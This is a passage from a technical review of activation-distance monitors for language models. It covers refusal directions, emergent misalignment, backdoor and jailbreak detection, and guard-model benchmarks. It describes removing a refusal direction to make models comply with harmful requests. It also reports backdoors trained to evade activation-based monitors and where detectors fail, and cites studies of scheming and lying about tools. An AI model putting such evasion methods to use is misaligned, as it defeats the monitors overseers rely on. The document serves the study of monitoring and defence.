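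Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found that 20 of 24 recent models also have massive activations by Sun and colleagues' criterion. The largest values ranged from the low hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and model size alone did not predict them.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer, after which residual connections (which add each layer's output to its input) carry them forward. According to *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the resulting near-constant hidden states work like extra parameters of the model. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and massive activations reappeared inside it, which suggests that they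 serve a purpose.

### When extreme values affect a detector

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that when one token's hidden state is much longer than the others in a text, a single direction dominates that text's hidden states. If the squared length of the first token's state is c times the total for all the others, the leading direction holds at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared length. For example, if the first token's state is 1,000 times as long as each of 1,000 others, c is 1,000 and the share is at least 99.9%. The effect on a detector depends on which token it reads.

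This figure describes the tokens of one text, without subtracting a mean, whereas most detectors use the last token across many prompts. In models where only the first token has a massive activation, a last-token detector would not measure it directly on prompts of more than one token. But in some models, including Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, massive activations also occur at punctuation marks and at common words such as "and", so the last token may have one on some prompts but not others.

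Averaging over tokens can also make the variance in a dimension mainly reflect prompt length. If the first token has a value of 2,557 in that dimension and the others are close to zero, the average is about 26 for a prompt of 100 tokens and 6 for one of 400. Leaving out the first token removes most of this effect.

Extreme variances also interfere with shrinkage. The two massive activations in LLaMA2-7B have standard deviations of 141 and 83. At a position where both occur, they alone raise the mean variance over 4,096 dimensions to about 6.5. Shrinkage of 10% then adds 0.65 to every variance, which is more than the variances of 0.09 to 0.36 that Sun and colleagues measured for ordinary values. Variation that the model hardly uses, in only two dimensions, therefore makes the detector much less sensitive in thousands of directions.

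### Behaviour that turns on one direction

Some important behaviour depends on very few directions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, refuse harmful requests. For each model, they took the difference between the average hidden state on 128 harmful instructions and the average on 128 harmless ones. They did this at different layers and token positions and chose the difference that worked best in validation tests.

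Removing the component of the hidden state along this direction, at every layer and token, made the models comply with many harmful requests. Adding the difference to the hidden states made them refuse harmless ones, such as listing the benefits of yoga. The team also built the removal into the model's weights. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the success rate of harmful requests from 7% to 79%. In the largest Llama 2 model, the rate reached only 4% with the default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), but 63% without it.

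A jailbreak that suppresses this direction may leave the hidden state within the normal range. The team found that certain adversarial suffixes, strings of text added to a harmful request, keep the refusal signal from spreading through the model. If the signal's value is then about the same as on harmless requests, it would not look unusual even in a test of this direction alone.

Later work has qualified the claim that there is only one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that the directions differed. Steering along any of them, however, produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing. Under some jailbreaks,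 the model still represents the request as harmful but does not refuse. The combination of values along the two directions could then be unusual even if each value is ordinary, so a detector that measured both might catch it.

Researchers have found similar structure in emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes it behave badly much more broadly. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on different narrow datasets develop nearly the same direction for this behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that removing a small set of directions from the hidden states eliminated the misalignment. In the artificial tasks of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a single direction could induce misalignment but only partly reverse it.

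It is less clear how much of a measured difference reflects the misalignment itself. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cautions that the average difference between aligned and misaligned responses may also encode their content or style. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break the hidden states of four models into features. Only 7% to 27% of the features shifted at all after fine-tuning, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift. But most of the features that shifted furthest concerned things like the structure of the conversation or particular tokens, so a large, concentrated shift can mostly reflect format.

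### Some shifts are easy to see

A direction that controls behaviour need not have low variance. Detection depends on how many standard deviations the hidden state moves along the direction, not on how much that movement changes behaviour. Studies that steer models along a direction do not always report the movement in standard deviations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that an earlier study of a similar axis never gave the axis's share of the variance.

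There is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning can leave obvious traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through models before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in hidden states at each of the first five tokens. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's hidden states made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated prompts.

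The team also gave the results to an AI agent that tried to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the hidden-state results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions. These changes lay largely along identifiable directions and were easy to detect, which is evidence against any general claim that a change of behaviour has only a faint effect on hidden states.

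Averaging over 10,000 samples reduces random variation a hundredfold, so a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is ten times the remaining noise. The same shift is almost impossible to detect on a single input. The comparison also requires the original model, and running both models on the same text removes much of the ordinary variation that affects a monitor.

The traces were also roughly constant across inputs. If a detector's builder fits the trusted mean after the fine-tuning, that mean includes the constant part of the shift, and subtracting the mean removes the evidence. A detector fitted to the original model would keep the evidence, but it might flag every input to the new model.

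More varied training can weaken or remove the traces. Mixing in as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data left the agent unable to identify the subject reliably. In one small Llama model, a tenth as much unrelated text reduced the traces to the baseline, although the model also learned the intended material less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

*Knowingly Wrong* describes a more worrying result by Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who studied models that are misaligned only when certain keywords or contexts are present. Mixing in other data hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the original training data. Such a model's behaviour changes from one input to the next, so a monitor has to detect the change from a single hidden state rather than an average over many.

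## Tests on language models trained to answer in two ways

Testing whether a distance can detect a change of mechanism from a single hidden state requires a model that changes its mechanism on cue. Mallen and colleagues built such models, which they called "quirky", by fine-tuning on questions that each name a character. They trained the models to answer correctly when the character was Alice and to give the answer produced by a faulty rule when it was Bob. Bob's answers are sometimes correct, but they always come from the same rule. In the Population task, for example, the question is whether the character thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants.

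### Fitting on easy questions, testing on hard ones

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each task separately, using a range of Alice-like and Bob-like names instead of the original two. Each hidden state in both models has 4,096 numbers. The models often learned to answer correctly first and learned Bob's faulty rule later. The team kept the version of each model with the lowest error on held-out questions, and on some tasks that version had not learned Bob's rule.

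The team ranked the questions in each task by difficulty. In Population, questions about smaller cities count as harder. They fitted the detector to a trusted set containing only Alice-like prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested it on both Alice-like and Bob-like prompts from the hardest quarter.

The team computed each test prompt's Mahalanobis distance at every layer and combined the distances from all layers into one score. The AUROC compares hard Bob-like prompts with hard Alice-like ones.

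On some questions the faulty rule gives the correct answer, so a detector that responded only to wrong answers would fail on them. The average AUROC was slightly higher on these questions than on those where the two characters disagree (0.828 against 0.790 for Mistral, and 0.750 against 0.712 for Llama). The distance therefore responds to something about Bob-like prompts other than the answer, which could be either the name or the rule.

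### Arithmetic and the other tasks

Averaged over all tasks, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but its performance differed sharply between tasks. The table gives the results by task, first for the score that combines Llama's layers and then for the average single layer of each model.

| Task | Llama, layers combined | Llama, average layer | Mistral, average layer |
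|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.891 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.907 | 0.899 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 0.930 | – |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| Population | 0.491 | 0.504 | 0.867 |
| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.597 |
| Hemisphere (of a city) | 0.517 | 0.513 | 0.812 |
| NLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.532 | 0.525 | 0.549 |
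| SciQ (science questions) | 0.365 | 0.419 | 0.464 |

With its layers combined, Llama averages an AUROC of 0.993 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.489 on the other five. No task has an AUROC near the overall average of 0.741.

Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on the test questions for Hemisphere, NLI and SciQ. There was therefore no faulty behaviour to detect, so Llama's poor results on these three tasks are not failures of the detector. EleutherAI checked this by measuring how much better each character's prompts predicted that character's own answers than the other character's, and taking the smaller of the two differences. It was below zero on all three tasks, which means that the model did not behave as intended for at least one of the characters.

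Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded unlearned tasks from their results, but Llama's average of 0.741 includes all ten tasks in the table. Without the three unlearned tasks, it rises to 0.857, above Mistral's reported average. The claim that detection works worse on the more capable model therefore depends largely on Population and Sentiment.

Llama had learned the faulty behaviour on both Population and Sentiment, but the distance still performed near chance. Sentiment is the clearer example, because the right answers in Population also shifted from all "true" in the easy Alice-like questions to all "false" in the hard ones. Using layer 10 alone would have raised the AUROC on Population from 0.491 to 0.621 but lowered it on Sentiment from 0.541 to 0.503. A builder with no examples of the anomaly could not know which layer to choose.

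Some of the remaining difference between the models arose because Llama learned the faulty behaviour less well. EleutherAI found that Llama was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks and leaned towards the correct answer even on Bob-like prompts. For Llama, detection tended to be better on tasks where the faulty behaviour was stronger, although Sentiment was an exception, with strong faulty behaviour but poor detection. The relationship was weaker for Mistral.

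Johnston and colleagues list modular addition as a task on which Mistral failed to learn the faulty behaviour, yet the distance at an average layer had an AUROC of 0.875 on it. The detector must have responded to something other than a fully learned faulty rule, and the unfamiliar names are an obvious candidate. A high AUROC in these experiments therefore does not by itself show that the distance detected a change of mechanism.

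### How far apart the two groups lie

The best predictor of success was the distance between the two groups of hidden states. For each model, task and layer, Johnston and colleagues computed a separation

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

S is the squared Euclidean distance between the average hidden states of the Alice-like and Bob-like test prompts, divided by the total variance of the hidden states. The total variance is summed over all directions, with both groups pooled.

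No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was an exception above 0.1, possibly because nearly all its trusted questions had the answer "true" and nearly all its test questions had the answer "false".

EleutherAI plotted the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance against the separation and found an S-shaped curve. Three points from particular layers of Mistral, on Population, subtraction and addition, lay well off the curve, with a fairly high AUROC despite a low separation. Llama generally had lower separations than Mistral, which fits its weaker results.

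The dilution calculation predicts a very similar curve. Suppose the hidden states are Gaussian with equal variance in all 4,096 directions, the two groups are the same size and differ only in their means, and the detector's builder knows the mean and covariance of the Alice-like group exactly. A separation S then corresponds to a shift of s standard deviations, where s² = 4,096 × S/(1 − S/4). The S/4 term accounts for the variance that the shift adds to the pooled variance.

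| Separation | Shift in standard deviations | AUROC of the whole-vector score | AUROC along the known direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 6.4 | 0.63 | over 0.999 |
| 0.03 | 11.1 | 0.83 | over 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 20.5 | 0.999 | over 0.999 |

The predicted AUROC rises from poor to nearly perfect as the separation increases from 0.01 to 0.1, the same range in which the experiments went from failure to success. The last column shows that even at a separation of 0.01, someone who knew the right direction could tell the two groups apart almost without error.

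The match may be partly a coincidence, because real hidden states do not vary equally in all directions. The separation measure weights directions as the Euclidean distance does, so in principle it can be a very poor guide to the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose one direction accounts for 90% of the total variance and the rest is split equally among the other 4,095. A shift of 20 standard deviations in one of the low-variance directions then gives a separation just under 0.01, but the exact Mahalanobis distance detects it with an AUROC above 0.99. A shift of one standard deviation in the high-variance direction gives a separation of about 0.73, but the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of only 0.50.

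If the real shifts had often looked like either of these, the separation would have predicted the results poorly. It predicted them well, so the shifts may mostly have occurred in directions of fairly typical variance. The detector may also have behaved more like a Euclidean distance than its formula suggests, because the trusted sets were small compared with the number of dimensions. A shift in low-variance directions would explain the three exceptional points, but other explanations are possible.

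The separation of the hidden states was only weakly related to how strongly the outputs differed. EleutherAI found that three measures based on the model's output scores for each answer explained only 9%, 18% and 21% of the variation in separation. A builder therefore can't judge from a model's outputs whether an activation distance will detect a change of behaviour.

### A detector without a single centre

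The failures may occur because a single mean and covariance describe the trusted data badly, as in the earlier example of two clusters for "yes" and "no". The local outlier factor avoids this problem. It compares the density of trusted examples around a new hidden state with the density around that state's nearest neighbours, so the trusted data can form any number of clusters.

Johnston and colleagues found that the local outlier factor's results correlated with those of the Mahalanobis distance at 0.97. Each data point gives the two detectors' AUROCs on one task at one layer, so they tended to succeed in the same settings but did not necessarily flag the same prompts. With Llama's layers combined, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.581 on Population and 0.488 on Sentiment. A poor choice of centre therefore seems unlikely to explain the failures on these tasks. Dilution could still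 explain them, because the local outlier factor also measures distances over all directions at once.

Much of the 0.97 correlation also comes from the gap between arithmetic and the other tasks. Two detectors that both score near 1 on one group of tasks and near 0.5 on another will correlate strongly even if their results within each group are unrelated. Among Llama's five non-arithmetic tasks, Sentiment had the highest AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance and the lowest for the local outlier factor. Detectors based on estimated effects on the output correlated less strongly with the Mahalanobis distance, at 0.60.

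### Reducing the separation on purpose

Separation and detection are correlated in the quirky models, but some other property of the tasks could affect both, such as whether the faulty rule requires a different calculation or just a different reading of the same evidence. Experiments on backdoors come closer to a causal test.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares detectors on language models with a simple trigger, a more complex trigger that depends on context, and a backdoor trained to evade detectors that read hidden states. The evaluation includes only normal inputs that produced normal responses and triggered inputs that activated the backdoor. This avoids the ambiguity in Llama's average on the quirky tasks, where the model never learned some of the behaviour. The Mahalanobis distance still performed near chance in some of these tests, even when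 further training had made the backdoor reliable.

The evasive backdoor is the most informative of the three. Its training penalizes the model when the hidden states of clean and triggered inputs are easy to separate. The model still behaved exactly as intended on both kinds of input, but the penalty made every baseline detector worse, including the Mahalanobis distance. Reducing the separation therefore impaired detection without changing the behaviour, which is better evidence than a correlation across tasks. However, the penalty can also change the hidden states in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the distance between the means.

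### How many directions changed

These results are consistent with a sum over thousands of directions hiding a small shift, but they don't show that the shift was confined to a few directions. The separation measure depends only on the total squared distance between the means, so it can have the same value whether one direction moves a long way or a thousand directions each move a little. With equal variances, the AUROC of the whole-vector score is also the same in both cases, so the S-shaped curve cannot distinguish them.

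An earlier progress note on Mistral, EleutherAI's *mad research update*, contains some clues. In a plot of the hidden states at layer 16, the Alice-like and Bob-like prompts for Population separated clearly along the top principal component. The same kind of plot for Sentiment did not separate the two kinds of prompt, but it did separate "true" from "false" answers and, less cleanly, questions on which the characters agreed from those on which they disagreed. At layer 28, the Alice-like and Bob-like prompts separated slightly.

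Such plots cover only the top four components, so they would not show a consistent shift in the hundredth. The result for Population is also ambiguous. If the team calculated the components from all the plotted prompts, the gap between the two groups would have added variance and could have produced the top component. That direction might then have had little variance on trusted inputs.

In the same note, a Mahalanobis distance restricted to the top principal components had an average AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.871 for the full distance. (The later paper gives 0.816 for the full distance on Mistral.) So on average, the directions outside the top components contributed useful information as well as noise. These averages don't show whether the same was true on the hard tasks.

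A researcher could measure directly how many directions the change occupies by using pairs of prompts that ask the same hard question, one with an Alice-like name and one with a Bob-like name, and subtracting one hidden state from the other in each pair. The researcher would whiten these differences with a covariance estimated from a large number of Alice-like prompts, then calculate how much of their squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, each chosen to capture as much as possible of what the earlier ones left. The change would be confined to one direction if that direction captured nearly all the squared length, and widespread if hundreds were needed. Pairs with two different Alice-like names would provide a baseline, since any change of name moves the hidden state somewhat.

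The researcher would next find out where the change lies relative to the ordinary variation. For each principal direction of the Alice-like data, they would divide the average squared deviation of Bob-like prompts by that of Alice-like prompts. *MaRS* calculates such a ratio for medical images, and Ren and colleagues similarly compared normal and anomalous images direction by direction. If dilution is the problem, the ratio should be well above 1 in a few directions and close to 1 in the rest. If the ratio were close to 1 everywhere but the paired differences were large, the faulty rule would be replacing one normal value with another.

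Neither calculation would separate the effect of the rule from that of the name, so the researcher would finish with an intervention. They would run a question on which the characters disagree, using a Bob-like name, and replace the values along the main directions of change with those from the matching Alice-like prompt. If the model then gave the correct answer, those directions would determine which rule it follows. If it kept following the faulty rule, they might only encode who was named.

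The explanations for Sentiment and Population may well differ. Quantum entropy, a score that also uses the unlabelled test inputs, reached an AUROC of 0.789 on Sentiment for Llama but only 0.538 on Population. On Sentiment, the hidden states therefore contained at least some difference that the Mahalanobis distance missed, as dilution would predict. There is no comparable sign of such a difference on Population.

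### Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour

The Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD) benchmark provides more favourable evidence for the Mahalanobis distance. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on about 85,000 conversations chosen to exclude seven kinds of failure, then tested them on those seven. They computed the distance on the guard model's final-layer hidden state at the last token. When combining the distance with the guard model's own score, they gave the distance the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations.

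The table gives the share of bad conversations that a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B catches at a threshold that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceed.

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed software tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
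| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |

The share rose from 31.3% to 38.1% on average, with each of the seven kinds weighted equally. Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% and 44.8%, because they also count familiar unsafe conversations, about 91% of which the guard model catches with or without the distance. They tested six guard models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and adding the distance, which takes little compute, raised this wider average by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points. In five of the six, the distance helped more than either alternative they tried, the text's perplexity (how improbable it is under a language model) or an instruction-tuned model's stated uncertainty.

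Adding the distance seems to help more when the threshold is less strict. In an appendix, it raises the wider average from 33.7% to 34.9% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2%. These figures are approximate, since the appendix gives 43.1% at a rate of 1%, while the main results give 44.8% at the same rate.

Feng and colleagues also examined why the distance helped more with some failures than others. In the guard model based on Qwen2.5-32B, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. The distance brought the largest relative gains on failures far from this line, such as insecure code and deception about tools. This agrees with the finding that separation matters, but relative gains are misleading when the starting rate is near zero. The share of insecure code caught rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain, while the share of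 jailbreaks caught rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. In percentage points, insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception gained least.

The benchmark is good evidence that the distance can help a safety classifier with unfamiliar conversations. It doesn't test for changes of mechanism, because the hidden states come from the guard model that reads the conversation, not from the model that misbehaved. If an assistant falsely reports that it has created a playlist, the guard model receives the same text, and the distance is the same, whatever mechanism produced the false report.

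## Why changes of style and format set off alarms

An activation distance responds to a text's style as well as its content, as the false alarms on harmless Swahili conversations showed. A new style can cause a false alarm by shifting the hidden state slightly in thousands of directions, or by shifting it a long way in a direction that the trusted inputs hardly use.

### Slight shifts in thousands of directions

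A change of language, register, length or template probably affects many of the features that a hidden state represents. Suppose it shifts each of 4,096 whitened directions by 0.3 standard deviations. A test on any one direction with a 1% false-positive rate would flag only 2% of the shifted inputs. But each direction adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the average squared distance, and together they add about 369. The squared distance normally has a standard deviation of only 90.5, so at the same false-positive rate the detector flags about 94% of inputs in the new style.

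The table compares this with other changes, using the earlier chi-square calculation and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Change | Added to the average squared distance | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations in every direction | 41 | 3% |
| 0.2 standard deviations in every direction | 164 | 30% |
| 0.3 standard deviations in every direction | 369 | 94% |
| Same mean, but fluctuations 5% larger in every direction | 420 | 98% |
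| 5 standard deviations in one direction | 25 | 2% |

The last row shows the change of mechanism from the dilution example. A harmless change of style can therefore set off the alarm almost every time, while a change of mechanism that is easy to see along its own direction almost never does.

Real hidden states may be less sensitive to style than this. If their overall variance has a standard deviation of 10% across inputs, the detector flags only about 7% of inputs with the 0.3 shift and about 1% of those with the five-standard-deviation shift.

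### Directions that the trusted set hardly uses

Suppose a trusted set contains only plain English questions, and one direction of the hidden state separates code from prose. The trusted inputs vary along this direction with a standard deviation of 0.05. A harmless prompt that contains code lies 1 unit from the mean, or 20 standard deviations. This adds 400 to its squared distance, and the detector flags about 97% of such prompts. Dividing by a small variance makes the detector sensitive to faint changes of mechanism, but also to any format the builder left out of the trusted set.

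The score alone can't distinguish this concentrated shift from a diffuse one of about 0.31 standard deviations in each of the 4,096 directions. A test of the largest whitened coordinate can, because it would flag practically every input with the concentrated shift and only about 2% of those with the diffuse one.

Adding examples of the new format to the trusted set reduces false alarms in both cases, for the same reason that contamination hides a change of mechanism. If 1% of the trusted inputs have the new format, and the format shifts the hidden state consistently, the false-alarm rate falls from 94% or 97% to about 7%.

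### Background and semantic shift

Researchers noticed the problem in text classifiers before anyone applied these distances to chat models. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguished semantic features, which help predict the label, from background features, which are independent of it. In a review, "best" is a semantic feature, while "movie" or "book" is background. A background shift changes the subject or style of the text, while a semantic shift introduces classes the classifier has never seen.

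They compared a detector based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model trained on the familiar texts, with one based on the classifier's lack of confidence in its answer. Perplexity is more similar to the Mahalanobis distance than confidence is, because both measure how unusual the whole input or hidden state is, including the parts that don't affect the answer.

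| Familiar texts and new texts | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of low confidence | Change in the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, then reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 points |
| SNLI, then RTE (two collections of inference questions) | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 points |
| Five news topics, then 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | – |

Perplexity separated business reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, although the classifier was slightly more accurate on the business reviews. It gave a similar AUROC for the inference questions, where accuracy collapsed. A strong reaction to a new style is therefore weak evidence of whether the model still works on it. Arora and colleagues suggest that when the shift is mainly in the background, adapting the model to the new texts may be more useful than detecting them.

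### Names and answers in the quirky models

The quirky models test how far a detector depends on superficial cues. In the original version, every normal prompt named Alice and every anomalous one named Bob. EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for a detector built on the outputs of probes, but any detector could have scored perfectly by responding only to the name.

Johnston and colleagues introduced 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the other twelve along with twelve of the Bob-like names. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition, and on many tasks it got much worse.

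The detector had probably been responding to the names. Once the normal test prompts also contained unfamiliar names, an unfamiliar name no longer marked a prompt as anomalous. The models may also have learned the faulty rule less well with 32 names to sort, which could explain part of the drop. EleutherAI found that the probe-based detector also got significantly worse, although a good probe for the model's answer should ignore the name.

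Another problem was that the right answers in SciQ and Population reversed, from over 99% "true" on the easy trusted questions to over 99% "false" on the hard test ones. In the earlier example, "yes" is at +10 along the answer direction and "no" is at −10. If 99% of the trusted answers are "yes", the mean along that direction is 9.8 and the variance is about 5. An ordinary "no" then adds 79 to the squared distance, compared with 1 for a balanced trusted set, while a "yes" adds only 0.2. When the right answer to nearly every test question is "no", a faulty rule that produces "yes" makes the hidden state look more normal than a correct answer would.

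This may be why Mistral's AUROC on SciQ was only 0.384 at layer 25. It can't explain Llama's similar result, since Llama never learned the faulty rule on that task. The effect also depends on how strongly the two kinds of prompt differ in other ways. Population's labels were completely reversed, yet Mistral's AUROC there was 0.947 at the same layer.

AUROC can hide the false alarms that such a shift would cause in use. Both groups of test prompts were hard, so raising every hard prompt's score equally would not change the ranking, but it could push many normal prompts over a threshold fitted on easy ones. In Population, EleutherAI found a substantial gap between the trusted prompts and the normal test prompts along the second principal component at layer 16, possibly because that component tracks city size. Sentiment showed no such gap at that layer, so a shift between easy and hard questions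 probably doesn't explain the detector's failure there.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints

Min and colleagues report some of the strongest results for an activation distance in language models. Their method, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, assumes that hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary inputs and jump when an attack redirects the model. It computes a diagonal Mahalanobis distance for the change between each pair of adjacent layers and combines these distances into one score.

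The team tested 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor, along with several kinds of jailbreak. It also tested prompt injections in two settings, question answering about emails and about code. The injections contained either a harmless instruction in words, such as a request to reply in cipher, or malicious code.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
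| Backdoor attacks that still succeeded | 4.2% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| "Do anything now" jailbreaks flagged | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks with gibberish suffixes flagged | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play jailbreaks flagged | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Plain harmful requests flagged | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Instructions in words flagged, both settings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
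| Code flagged in the email task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code flagged in the coding task | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Clean inputs flagged in the backdoor tests | 12.5% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 15.7% |

Without the detector, the backdoor attacks succeeded at least 78% of the time, and most succeeded almost every time. The averages for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B each leave out one model that showed the backdoor behaviour even on clean inputs. Including those models raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%.

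The results for inserted code depend on how ordinary code is in each setting. In emails, where code is out of place, detection was perfect for all four models. In the coding task, where the trusted examples also contained code, the detection rate for Llama-3-8B fell to 43%, with 17% of clean inputs also flagged, but detection was still perfect for the larger Qwen model.

In one set of coding prompts given to Llama-3-8B, the clean prompt scored 4.24, below the threshold of 5.57. Adding an instruction to insert code that opens a remote shell lowered the score to 3.65, but adding a harmless request to reply in a simple cipher raised it to 16.47.

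The jailbreak tests suggest a similar sensitivity to form. On Llama-3-8B, the detector flagged plain harmful requests much less often than requests wrapped in a jailbreak. A supervised detector separated plain harmful requests from clean prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model, so the hidden states did contain information about the harm. Min and colleagues conclude that their score picks up framing and structure more reliably than harmful meaning. They did not put the same jailbreak templates around harmless requests, which would have shown how much the templates alone raise the score.

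*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) found a similar pattern in text classifiers. Its score, which measures how smoothly representations change between layers, beat all the other methods on background shift but did less well on semantic shift.

### Checking for an effect of length

Inserted text makes a prompt longer, so length alone might raise the score. Min and colleagues checked this for instructions written in words by comparing each injected prompt with its clean version. The score tended to rise less when the inserted text was longer, with correlations between −0.17 and −0.67 across the eight combinations of model and setting.

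The effect size, which is the average increase divided by the standard deviation of the increases, was between 1.36 and 3.11 before they controlled for length and between 3.51 and 8.59 afterwards. The main text describes the effect size as three to seven times larger after the control, but the tables imply a factor of about 1.5 to 5.

This is good evidence that the score doesn't just rise with length. It could still rise whenever any passage is added, because every injected prompt had an added passage and no clean prompt did. A better control would add a harmless passage of the same length and layout, such as a quoted notice in an email. The injected passages in the published examples also begin with a bracketed label marking an instruction to the assistant. That label can't be the whole explanation, because the code that Llama-3-8B missed had one too.

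### The low-variance claim and the false alarms

Min and colleagues argue that the most informative anomalies appear in low-variance dimensions, where clean inputs vary little and an attack causes a large shift, so they divide each component by its standard deviation. But they don't break the score down by variance, so their detection rates don't establish the claim. Recomputing the results with only the low-variance half of the components would test it directly.

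If the claim is correct, the same low-variance components could also cause false alarms. They have low variance on the 200 clean examples, but a harmless format missing from those examples may shift them as far as an attack does. The team found that a general set of instructions did not work for calibrating the detector on emails or coding questions, and that the 200 examples must match the intended use.

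Matching them still left the false-positive rate above the 10% target, at 13% to 22% in the jailbreak tests and 13% to 19% in the injection tests. The paper attributes the excess to random variation in a sample of 200, but random variation should also put some of the averages below the target, and none are.

A more likely cause is that the leave-one-out step refits only the stage that merges the layers. The example being scored still contributes to each component's mean and standard deviation, so it looks slightly too typical. With 4,096 independent Gaussian components, the squared distance at one layer would average about 83 less for an example used in the fit than for a new one, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. Some of the false alarms may therefore not be caused by style.

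The team also trained backdoors to evade the detector. Under moderate pressure to keep the score low, none of the three attacks evaded the detector. Under the strongest pressure, one succeeded 76.5% of the time, while the other two succeeded 16.5% and 4% of the time. A version of the detector that monitored a single layer was much easier to evade.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the score hardly distinguished questions the models answered wrongly from those they answered correctly. The AUROC was between 0.475 and 0.580 on the three models tested. According to the paper, nothing about the prompt is unusual in these cases.

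### False alarms in other recent monitors

*Watch the Weights* (2025) tested a simpler distance as a backdoor detector. It measured the length of the difference between a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning, and set the threshold so that about 2% of 5,000 ordinary chatbot prompts would exceed it. The false-positive rate was much higher on harmful prompts without the backdoor trigger, and some of these scored higher than harmful prompts with it. The models' fine-tuning had included safety training as well as the backdoor, and both left large differences in the hidden states.

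Detectors trained on labelled examples of attacks also raise false alarms. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier trained on activations flagged 6.8% of benign prompts at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.4% to 4.4% for three text-based safeguards. These averages can hide large differences between sources. In the same paper, a language model told to judge prompts as a security analyst flagged 18.9% of benign prompts overall but 91.1% of benign emails from BIPIA, the benchmark that Min and colleagues used for prompt injection.

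*PIDS-Bench* (2026) isolated the effect of format on detectors that read only the text. A fine-tuned classifier flagged 72% of benign prompts wrapped in JSON and 92% of benign prompts with a prefix that resembled an instruction. Activation distances are therefore not the only detectors sensitive to format, although a distance fitted only to trusted data has no labels to learn from that a format is harmless.

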